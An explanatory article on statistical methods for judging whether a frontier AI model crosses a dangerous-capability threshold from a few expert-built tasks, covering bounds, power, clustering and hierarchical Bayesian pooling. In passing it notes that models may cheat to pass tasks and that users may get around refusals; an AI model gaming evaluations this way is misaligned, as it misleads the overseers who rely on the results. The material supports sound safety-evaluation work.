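# Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold from a few costly expert-built tasks

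## Capability thresholds and the few tasks that test them

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or doing the work of AI researchers. The results help the company decide whether to release the model as it is, add safeguards first or hold it back. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. This policy is called a frontier safety framework. Twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

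Many thresholds are verbal descriptions of a capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone has to turn that description into tasks a model can attempt and decide what score counts as crossing the threshold. An example protocol that METR published in 2024 lists four actions a threshold could govern: holding the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), using the model inside the company, deploying it, and building an improved version. All except deployment can happen before any public release.

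Most models are easy to judge against a danger threshold. Developers run automated benchmarks, which take days, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it usually enough if the new model is clearly weaker than one the developer has already judged safe. Models near a threshold are harder to judge, so developers turn to expert-built tasks, which specialists design, check and often time themselves on. Each task takes so much work that there are few of them, so developers tend to have the least evidence about these models.

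### Why the tasks are few

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) documents unusually well how much work its tasks took to build. The test measures how well a model plans machine-learning experiments and learns from the results, which matters for thresholds on automated AI research. Its eight tasks took an average of about 30 hours each to design and implement. Each task also had to pass checks: a review of trial runs by AI agents, deliberate attempts to break the task, and an attempt by a person.

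A model's score means little without a skilled human's score to compare it with, so Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, assigned at least two to each task, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. A human run cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing, while a run of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282. At those prices, two human runs on each of eight tasks cost about $146,000, and six model runs on each task cost about $13,500. Extra model runs cost much less than new tasks, which tempts evaluators to add runs when they need more tasks.

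Longer tasks require more expert time and money. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimated that two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost a million dollars, not counting the work of inventing the tasks. Evaluators need such long tasks because a suite can measure a model's ability only if the model solves some of the tasks and fails others, as the newsletter Understanding AI explained. METR's main suite has over a hundred tasks, but by early 2026 the best models reliably solved all but a dozen or so, according to the same employee, so only those remaining tasks could still help show what the models couldn't do.

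Specialists' time and calendar time may be tighter limits than money. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with "a few million dollars" and about a month, which is little next to the cost of training a frontier model. But a model may solve a new set of tasks before experts have finished building it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update of METR's suite added much longer tasks. For now, experts still have to design new evaluations. Kinniment and colleagues also asked AI models to design some, but METR's staff judged none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

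Secrecy further limits the supply of tasks. Once a task is public, its solution can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Jaffe and Sherburn withhold their tasks for this reason. A US government testing programme announced in July 2026 also keeps its data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outsiders can't check a hidden task for flaws or reuse it, so each group has to build its own.

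Even running finished tasks is slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task and about 1,000 runs per model. These could in theory be done in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks turn out to need repair, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

### From an attempt to a decision

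Getting from one run of a model to a decision about safeguards takes several inferences. Repeated attempts at a task give an estimate of how often the model succeeds at it. Success on the tested tasks is treated as evidence of success on a wider set of similar ones, and that in turn as evidence of a danger in the world. The size of the danger then informs the choice of safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a chain of inferences like this for cyberattacks. It presents them as a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and lists the "defeaters" that could break particular links.

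An agent's results vary by chance. METR saw large differences between repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. An agent can also fail for reasons other than inability, such as a crashed tool, an exhausted computing budget, or poor prompting. When two of the models they tested refused one of the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. That seems right for a test of dangerous ability, since a determined user may find a way around a refusal. Successes need checking too, because a model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task.

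The task itself may also be ambiguous or broken, or its human baseline may be unreliable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case in which the human baselines were so noisy that the comparison with the model flipped on two of five tasks. The reviewers listed this as an open weakness.

The inference from the chosen tasks to the wider set gets less attention than it should. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on a test's fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them). A threshold concerns the larger population. With enough attempts, an evaluator can measure a model's success rate on ten particular tasks almost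 exactly and still know little about how it would do on other tasks of the same kind.

This matters more when the tasks differ more, and they differ a lot. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *TasteVal*, results for single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Opus 5.5 uses experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as their best human experts do, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

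The wider set of tasks is also often unclear. METR wrote in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), about an earlier enlargement of its suite, that the new tasks likely came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Tasks also come in families of similar problems, and a model tends to do well or badly across a whole family, so ten tasks from two families provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

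Repeating a task more times does not establish whether success on it means the model is dangerous. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it does show that writing a protocol can be very different from carrying one out.

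Developers also choose tasks partly for convenience. METR's paper on its suite, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, says that all the tasks can be scored automatically and that very few punish a single mistake, partly because human baselines are cheaper to collect on forgiving tasks. These features probably make models look more capable than they would be in messier work. Tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that fails a test of one supposed obstacle to building a weapon may still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

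To choose safeguards from a test score under METR's protocol, a developer has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, estimate how likely a model with that score is to cause one, and adjust for improvements that may come after the test. The people who make these choices often have an interest in the result. Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators may face commercial pressure to pick tasks on which the model does badly.

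### Two errors, two intervals

A developer can miss a capability, by judging a model to be below a threshold it has crossed, or raise a false alarm, by judging it to be above a threshold it has not crossed. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may lean towards false alarms when they decide which models to examine more closely, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than extra testing. This is harder to accept when a false alarm delays a product or keeps a useful model from people who would benefit from it than when it only adds a week of tests.

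Showing that a model has a capability can also take less evidence than ruling it out. One success may be enough if the model did not cheat, had not seen the answer, and got no decisive help from a person, though a threshold that requires reliable success needs more. To rule a capability out, a developer has to show, to a stated standard of evidence, that the model is below the threshold, and that claim covers tasks nobody ran and prompts nobody tried. Developers have mostly relied on this second kind of claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to argue that a system is safe because it crosses no capability threshold, with most of the work going into justifying the thresholds and the validity of the tests.

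Under METR's protocol, a developer whose safety case depends on 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold computes an interval around the model's score. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer either reruns all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold, correcting for the repeated checks, or treats the model as having crossed it. This rule sensibly requires the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. But rerunning the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between attempts.

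Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly confuse confidence intervals with credible intervals. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value, but this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in the one interval they have. A 95% credible interval does give that probability, but only in combination with a prior, an explicit starting assumption about which values are plausible. Someone who asks how likely it is that a model is over the line is asking for a credible interval, and with only a few tasks the prior can noticeably change the answer. Neither kind of interval gets wider when the tasks are a poor stand-in for the danger, unless the analyst builds that doubt into the statistical model.

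### Ten tasks and a 30% line

Suppose a developer has ten expert-built tasks and runs its new model eight times on each. The developer's framework requires action if the model's true average success rate exceeds 30%. This rate is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over all tasks of this kind, not only these ten.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
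| Successes in 8 attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The model succeeded in 12 of 80 attempts, or 15%, which is half the threshold. That result alone is not enough to call the model safe.

Seven of the twelve successes come from task 10. Without that task, the score is 5 out of 72, about 7%. If two of the six unsolved tasks had been as easy for the model as task 10, the score would have been 26 out of 80, or 32.5%, and the developer would have had to act. So whether the model crosses the threshold depends heavily on how common tasks like task 10 are in the wider set, and the developer has seen only one in a sample of ten.

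The 80 attempts provide less information than 80 independent observations would, because the eight attempts at each of the 10 tasks mostly repeat the same information. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would be equally informative, is somewhere between 10 and 80, and probably much closer to 10 with results this uneven.

The choice of measure also matters. The model solved four of the ten tasks (40%) at least once. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer and has time for eight tries would care more about that 40% than about the 15% average. The invented framework uses the average, so 15% is the figure to compare with its 30% threshold, but whoever set that threshold should have considered retries.

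Better prompts or tools might also raise the score. A developer who thinks the model is probably below the threshold could still reasonably add the safeguards if missing a dangerous capability would be far worse than a false alarm.

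## What a few successes or failures can prove

A standard significance test starts from the hypothesis that there is no effect and looks for evidence against it. A developer who tested for a dangerous capability that way could pass by running a small, noisy test and finding nothing. To rule a capability out, the developer has to start from the hypothesis that the model has it and succeeds at some rate p0 or more. The developer may call the model below the threshold only if its results would be unlikely under that hypothesis.

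Food regulators in Europe already require companies that claim a product is safe to prove it. According to *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a drug company has to reject the hypothesis that its drug has no effect, while a company that wants to show a food is safe has to reject the hypothesis that it has an effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* uses the same logic for field studies of pesticides when earlier tests have not ruled out a risk. It notes that under the usual approach, people often take a failure to find harm as proof that there is none.

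The hypothesis has to use a success rate above zero as its cutoff. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains, for medical studies, that no amount of data can establish that a quantity has one exact value. Data can rule out a range of values, though, so a developer can support the claim that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time, but not that it can never succeed.

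### Runs of failures

Suppose a model fails all of n independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the same bound for small drug trials in which no patient has the side effect doctors are worried about.

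Ten straight failures give an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate, and twenty give about 14%. A developer needs 9 straight failures to rule out a rate of 30%, 59 to rule out 5% and 299 to rule out 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that 3/n, where n is the sample size, approximates the bound well when n is above about 30.

A single success can change the conclusion. Suppose for now that the developer with ten tasks and a 30% threshold runs each task only once. With no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 26%, and the developer can rule the capability out. With one success, the bound rises to 39%. The developer needs at least six successes to show at the same standard that the rate is above 30%, so one to five successes leave the question open.

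One success may be enough to show that a model has a capability, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. It can even favour the lower of two possible rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that gives harmful output on 1% of prompts with one that does so on 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, the first should produce about five harmful outputs and the second between two and three. Seeing exactly one is therefore about seven times as likely under the lower rate.

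### Power

The 5% standard limits how often a developer clears a model that is at or over the threshold. Power is the chance of clearing a model that is below it. With ten tasks run once each, power is low. A model with a true success rate of 15%, half the threshold, fails all ten tasks, and so is cleared, only 20% of the time. Even a model with a true rate of 5% is cleared only 60% of the time.

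Larger tests have the same problem if they allow no successes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time is well below a 5% threshold, but it has only a 55% chance of failing 59 attempts in a row. If the developer plans 181 attempts and allows up to four successes, the test gives the same protection against missing a dangerous capability and clears this model 96% of the time. That improvement requires about three times as many independent attempts, a large increase when each one needs a new expert-built task.

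*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI evaluations. It derives exact tests and power curves for k successes in n independent trials, along with a sequential version that can stop early. Using these tools on published data, it finds that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

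The models in those evaluations may still have lacked the capabilities. A result that passes the reversed test also counts despite low power, because it has met the 5% standard even if the developer was lucky to get it. The problem is that some reports treat "we found nothing" as a pass when the test was too small to find much.

Developers also claim that a new model is safer than the last one, and supporting that claim takes far more data. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful output are enough to bound the harm rate below 1%, but that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, at 80% power. A developer with an absolute threshold can avoid running that many prompts by testing the new model against the threshold directly.

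### Eighty attempts on ten tasks

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts on one task are not. In the ten-task example, if the model has solved task 10 on six of seven tries, it will probably solve it on the eighth, and if it has failed task 1 seven times, it will probably fail again.

It also isn't always obvious what counts as an attempt. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous reply. This is one attempt, and a second would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed.

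The standard correction is to divide the total number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which gives the effective sample size. Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. In the example, the effective sample size is 80 if ρ is 0. It falls to 10 if ρ is 1, meaning that the model always succeeds or always fails on a given task.

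A developer who treats all 80 attempts as independent gets a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 80), or about 4 percentage points. To use tasks as the unit instead, the developer divides the standard deviation of the ten tasks' success rates (28 points) by √10, which gives about 9 points. The variance is five times as large, so ρ is about 0.57 and the effective sample size is about 16.

In the first calculation, which counts attempts, the 30% threshold is almost four standard errors above the score of 15%, and the apparent chance that the model is above the threshold is about 0.01%. In the second, which counts tasks, the threshold is 1.7 standard errors above the score, and the chance is about 6%, using a t distribution to allow for having only ten tasks. Strictly, these are the chances of a score this low if the true rate were exactly 30%, and reading them as probabilities about the model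 requires a roughly flat prior. The 95% upper bound is 22% in the first calculation and 31% in the second, so a developer would clear the model if it counted attempts but not if it counted tasks.

The 6% figure is rough, because the t distribution is only accurate here if the average over tasks varies roughly symmetrically, and these data are heavily skewed. The error probably makes the model look safer than it is. Without task 10, the nine remaining tasks would have had a lower average and a smaller spread, and the same method would have given an upper bound of only 15%. A sample could easily miss such a task. If one in ten tasks in the wider set were like task 10, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 35% of the time.

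More attempts on the same tasks hardly help. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of the average score into two parts. For M tasks with N attempts each, it equals (B + W/N)/M, where B is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance of a single attempt within a task. Raising N reduces only the second part. Estimating B and W from the ten-task example gives these standard errors for other designs:

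| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 10 | unlimited | 8.4 |
| 20 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 80 | 1 | 4.1 |

The last two designs also use 80 attempts, and both do better than unlimited attempts on ten tasks. Someone would have to build the extra tasks, and the comparison assumes that they would vary as much as the first ten. But a developer who has already run eight attempts per task would gain little from running more on the same tasks.

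The same formula applies to task families, with m as the number of tasks in a family. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of this grouping on a set of school maths problems, many of which share a template. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. Nominal 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, so they contained the true score 99% of the time in the first case and only 51% in the second.

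Some groupings matter much less. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in Qiu's maths problems, but in a benchmark of real programming tasks, the software project a task came from typically accounted for about 3%. A developer has to measure the correlation within its task families before it can say how much that correlation reduces precision.

### Why the bell curve fails here

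Many AI evaluations get their error bars from the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of a large enough number of independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made an influential case for this method when many reports gave no error bars. Miller also recommended clustered standard errors, which account for related questions, and found that on one reading-comprehension benchmark they were three times as large as the naive ones. But a worked example in the same paper suggests that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions, which is impractical when experts have to build each task.

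The approximation is unreliable with few tasks. After ten failures in ten attempts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the developer were certain. Bowyer and colleagues tested less extreme cases by simulating evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and known true success rates. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. When questions came in clusters, intervals using Miller's clustered standard errors also contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters gave intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size they tried.

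For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a corrected version of the normal interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. They consider the exact method, used for the bounds above, too conservative. Their advice is reasonable for general benchmarking, where overly wide intervals waste information.

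It is less convincing for ruling out danger. After ten failures in ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26% by the exact method, 24% with the Bayesian prior and 21% by Wilson's. A model with a true success rate of 22% would fail all ten attempts about 8% of the time, so a developer using Wilson's bound would wrongly rule out that rate more often than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. Bowyer and colleagues judged the methods mainly by their average performance over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer making a safety claim should care more about the worst case near its threshold, where the exact bound keeps the error rate at 5% or less.

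### When every attempt fails

If the model had failed all 80 attempts in the example, the developer could not estimate ρ, because there would be no variation to divide into shares between and within tasks. The developer would have to assume a value.

The upper bound depends heavily on the assumed value of ρ. With ρ = 0, zero successes in 80 attempts give a bound of 3.7%. With ρ = 1, the 80 attempts count as only ten, and the bound is 26%. With the 0.57 from the original data, a beta-binomial model, in which success rates vary from task to task, gives a bound of about 12%. (Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula, which is defined only for a whole number of independent trials. Doing so here would give 17%.) All of these bounds rule out a 30% success rate, but if the threshold were 10%, the developer could clear the model only by assuming that ρ was low.

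Earlier results can supply a value for ρ. Qiu used data from ten earlier AI agents on the programming benchmark to predict how much a typical later agent's score would vary when its tasks came from only a few projects, and the predictions were usually within 3%. On the maths problems, intervals that were widened using a small pilot sample covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time. For the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, the same correction gave coverage as low as 76%. This limits its use for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker may be able to retry. Borrowing ρ from weaker models is also risky, because the first tasks that a stronger model starts to solve may all be of one kind.

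A cautious developer can avoid choosing ρ by counting each task once, however many times the model failed it. The resulting 26% bound holds for any ρ, but it still assumes the tasks are independent of one another. If the ten tasks were really five pairs of near-duplicates, the safe count would be five and the bound would rise to 45%, so even 80 failures in 80 attempts would not rule out a 30% success rate.

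### Testing several capabilities

Developers usually test for more than one danger. Whether they need a stricter standard for each test depends on the claim they want to make.

Suppose a developer tests for five capabilities and will release the model without extra safeguards only if the tests rule out all five. Each test can use the ordinary 5% level. The developer can clear a dangerous model by mistake only if a test rules out a capability the model has, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The other four tests can only make this mistake less likely. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Drug trials use it when a treatment has to work on all of several measures, and *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* confirms that the significance level doesn't need to be adjusted.

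The developer needs a correction if it wants to make a separate claim about each capability and keep the chance that any claim is wrong to at most 5%. If all five capabilities sat exactly at their thresholds and the tests were independent, the chance of wrongly ruling out at least one could reach 23%. The US Food and Drug Administration makes the same point about drugs in guidance quoted by RAPS, a regulatory-affairs organisation. It says that if success on either of two independent measures is enough, the chance of a false positive is about 10%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections for this case. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, each test is allowed a 1% chance of error, and ruling out a 5% success rate takes 90 straight failures instead of 59.

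The same problem arises when a developer runs several tests of one capability and accepts the most reassuring result. If the developer instead requires a reassuring result from every test, no correction is needed.

That requirement also causes more false alarms. If each of two independent tests has 80% power, the chance of passing both is 64%, a figure that *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives for drug trials. With five such tests the chance is 33%, so a model safely below every threshold would usually fail at least one. Drug researchers compensate with larger samples. In an example from *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, a trial that needs 64 people per group for one measure needs 83 if the treatment has to succeed on two. Similarly, a developer would need more independent tasks for each capability.

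## Partial pooling across tasks and models

A developer that can't afford more tasks still has to decide how much the results on one task should inform its estimate for another. With no pooling, it estimates each task's success rate from that task's attempts alone. With complete pooling, it assumes every task has the same success rate and estimates that rate from all the attempts together. With partial pooling, it estimates each task's success rate from that task's attempts and the results on the other tasks, giving the other tasks more weight when the tasks resemble one another.

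In the ten-task example, no pooling gives estimated success rates of 0% for the six unsolved tasks and 88% for task 10, while complete pooling gives 15% for all ten. Neither set of estimates is believable. Eight failures in eight attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, and a model with a 15% chance per attempt would succeed at least seven times in eight attempts in only about one of every 84,000 sets of eight. Complete pooling also treats all 80 attempts as independent, which makes the average look more precise than it is, as the previous section showed.

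### A model with two levels

Partial pooling needs a statistical model with one level for attempts and another for tasks. Suppose the AI model succeeds yᵢ times in n attempts at task i, where its true success rate is pᵢ. The first level is ordinary coin-flipping:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(n, pᵢ)

The second level describes how the success rates vary from task to task. The logit-normal version puts each rate on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, and assumes a bell curve there:

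logit(pᵢ) = μ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here μ sets the typical difficulty and τ the spread between tasks. The beta-binomial version assumes instead that the rates follow a beta distribution:

pᵢ ~ Beta(α, β)

The average success rate is then α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation ρ from the previous section is 1/(α + β + 1). This version has a simple formula for each task's estimate:

estimate = w × (the task's own score) + (1 − w) × (the average over tasks), where w = n/(n + α + β)

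The estimate shrinks towards the average, and the shrinkage weight w controls how far. w rises with the number of attempts and with the differences between tasks. The logit-normal version has no such formula and needs a computer, but adding predictors such as task length or extra levels such as task families is easier. Pilditch (2026) chose it over the beta-binomial in *Knowing When to Stop* because the computation was more reliable.

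Partial pooling goes back to Charles Stein and Willard James, who showed in 1961 that when estimating three or more unrelated averages with normally distributed errors, one can always lower the expected total squared error by shrinking all the estimates towards a common point. In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained this as a way of learning a prior from the data. When they used the first 45 times at bat of 18 baseball players to predict each player's average for the rest of the season, shrinkage cut the total squared error by more than two thirds. Andrew Gelman and others later made full Bayesian versions routine in the social sciences. But the guarantee covers only the total error, so shrinkage can worsen the estimate for an unusual case, which may be the one that matters in a danger test.

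### Why the ten tasks lend each other so little

Matching the beta-binomial to the average (15%) and to the between-task correlation (0.57) gives α ≈ 0.11 and β ≈ 0.65. The weight on a task's own score is then 8/8.76, or 91%. The estimate for a task with no successes in eight attempts rises from 0% to about 1%, and the estimate for task 10 falls from 88% to about 81%.

The nine other tasks together count for α + β extra attempts at the task being estimated, which here is 0.76. This low weight is reasonable because the tasks differ so much that results on the others are weak evidence about any one of them. If ρ had been 0.1, the other tasks would have counted for nine attempts, and the estimates would have moved to about 8% and 49%.

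The second level is more useful for predicting how the AI model will do on a task that nobody has built. Its predicted success rate averages 15% across new tasks, but only about 6% of new tasks should have a rate between 10% and 20%. About 54% should have a rate below 1%, and about 13% should have a rate above 50%. So if an attacker's problem resembles these tasks, the AI model will most likely be useless for it, but there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that it succeeds more than half the time.

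### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a framework for analysing evaluations this way. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) nests repeated attempts within items, items within subdomains (single benchmarks, in its examples) and subdomains within domains such as coding or reasoning. Several AI models can take the same items. Estimates share information across levels, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark slightly lowers the estimate for another.

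The HiBayES paper compares its framework with simpler methods in three cases. In the first, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%), close to the raw scores. The raw average over all answers is about 78%, because most items tested reasoning, whereas HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both. An analyst could also get the midpoint by averaging the two domain scores, so the gain from HiBayES is the wider interval, which reflects having sampled only two domains.

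The second case compared the same model with OpenAI's GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items each. HiBayES and ordinary t-tests found much the same differences. On one coding benchmark, the HiBayES intervals for the two models were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%. With that much data, partial pooling hardly changes the conclusion.

The third case is closest to testing for dangerous capabilities. Four AI models attempted GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. Two of the models were run at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues fitted a beta-binomial and a plain binomial model to the 11,650 results, and the beta-binomial did better on WAIC, a measure of how well a statistical model should predict new data. They recommend the beta-binomial for agent evaluations in general.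 The ten-task example has the same all-or-nothing pattern, so their result supports using a beta-binomial there too.

None of the three cases checks HiBayES against a known true success rate. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues did use known rates, so they are better evidence that models of this general kind produce intervals that contain the true rate as often as they should. The institute's summary for practitioners, UK AISI's *HiBayES*, presents the framework as a way to save money by using less data. That seems right if the saving comes from fewer repeated attempts at each task, but it is much less plausible if it comes from fewer tasks, since no analysis can make up for the kinds of task that a small suite leaves out.

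### Newer methods for agents

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES models with three alternatives, including the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the HiBayES estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a statistical model with a very strong prior would give stable estimates even if they were wrong.

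Others prefer methods that need no prior. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate computers. For each app, it resamples scenarios, then the settings of the environment, then individual runs. This works well with many scenarios, but a bootstrap can only reuse existing tasks. With the ten example tasks, 35% of resamples would leave out task 10, and none could contain a new task that was as easy for the model as task 10. If every attempt had failed, the bootstrap interval would have zero width, just like the bell-curve interval.

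NIST tested generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the logit-normal model above, on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did for performance on the wider population of questions. NIST notes that this precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check.

### When the prior decides the answer

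A Bayesian analyst has to give τ or ρ a prior, and with ten tasks that choice has a lot of influence on how far the estimates shrink. A statistics course text, *Section 5.8 Hierarchical Models and Partial Pooling*, says that the data determine the shrinkage, not the analyst, which is true when there are many groups.

The table below shows how much. It assumes a fixed value of ρ and a flat prior on the average success rate. The last column shows how well each value of ρ explains the ten results, scaled so that ρ = 0.57 scores 1. The single-task estimates fix the average success rate at 15%.

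| Assumed ρ | 0 of 8 becomes | 7 of 8 becomes | Chance that the average exceeds 30% | 95% upper bound | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 49% | 0.2% | 22% | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 71% | 2% | 27% | 0.7 |
| 0.57 | 1% | 81% | 15% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 85% | 34% | 45% | 0.2 |

The results count heavily against 0.1, but they hardly distinguish 0.3 from 0.57. A developer that assumed 0.3 would clear the model, because the upper bound is below the 30% threshold, and one that assumed 0.57 would not. (The 15% chance in the third row is higher than the 6% from the t distribution in the previous section because the beta-binomial allows for skewed results and the flat prior treats high averages as plausible from the start.)

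A prior over many values of ρ is easier to defend than a single guess. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely under the prior, the chance that the average exceeds 30% is roughly 12%. The prior that Luettgau and colleagues used for this part of their GAIA model puts more weight on tasks being alike, and the chance is then about 7%. Both figures are above the 5% standard, so the developer can't clear the AI model under either prior and doesn't have to decide which prior is better.

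Copying a prior from a larger evaluation can seriously distort the results. For the spread between domains, Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior (the right half of a bell curve) with a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale. They call such priors mildly informative, and with thousands of items per domain, the data easily outweigh them. Using the same prior for the spread between the ten example tasks would pool them almost completely. It would pull task 10 from 88% to about 16% and put the upper bound on the average at about 22%, well below the threshold.

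Statisticians have argued about this prior for decades. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that a popular "noninformative" choice, the inverse-gamma family, can cause serious problems, and recommended a long-tailed half-t distribution when there are few groups. In a simulation study, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors also gave less biased estimates of the spread than inverse-gamma priors in most settings. By 2018 Gelman was favouring a half-normal with a scale of 1, according to *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*. The half-normal may be a sensible general default, but it gives less than a 1% chance to a spread of 3 or more on the logit scale, and the ten tasks seem to need a spread of around 3.

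Gelman writes in *3 new priors you can’t do without, for coefficients and variance parameters* that almost any prior works with enough groups, but real problems rarely have enough, so an informative prior is best. Extra attempts don't solve the problem and can make it worse. In a simulation in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026), a hierarchical model had to estimate the spread between groups from only two groups. Its nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with one observation per group, but only 68% of the time with ten. When the model was given the true spread, coverage stayed at 90%. Two groups is an extreme case, but a suite whose tasks come from two families has only two groups.

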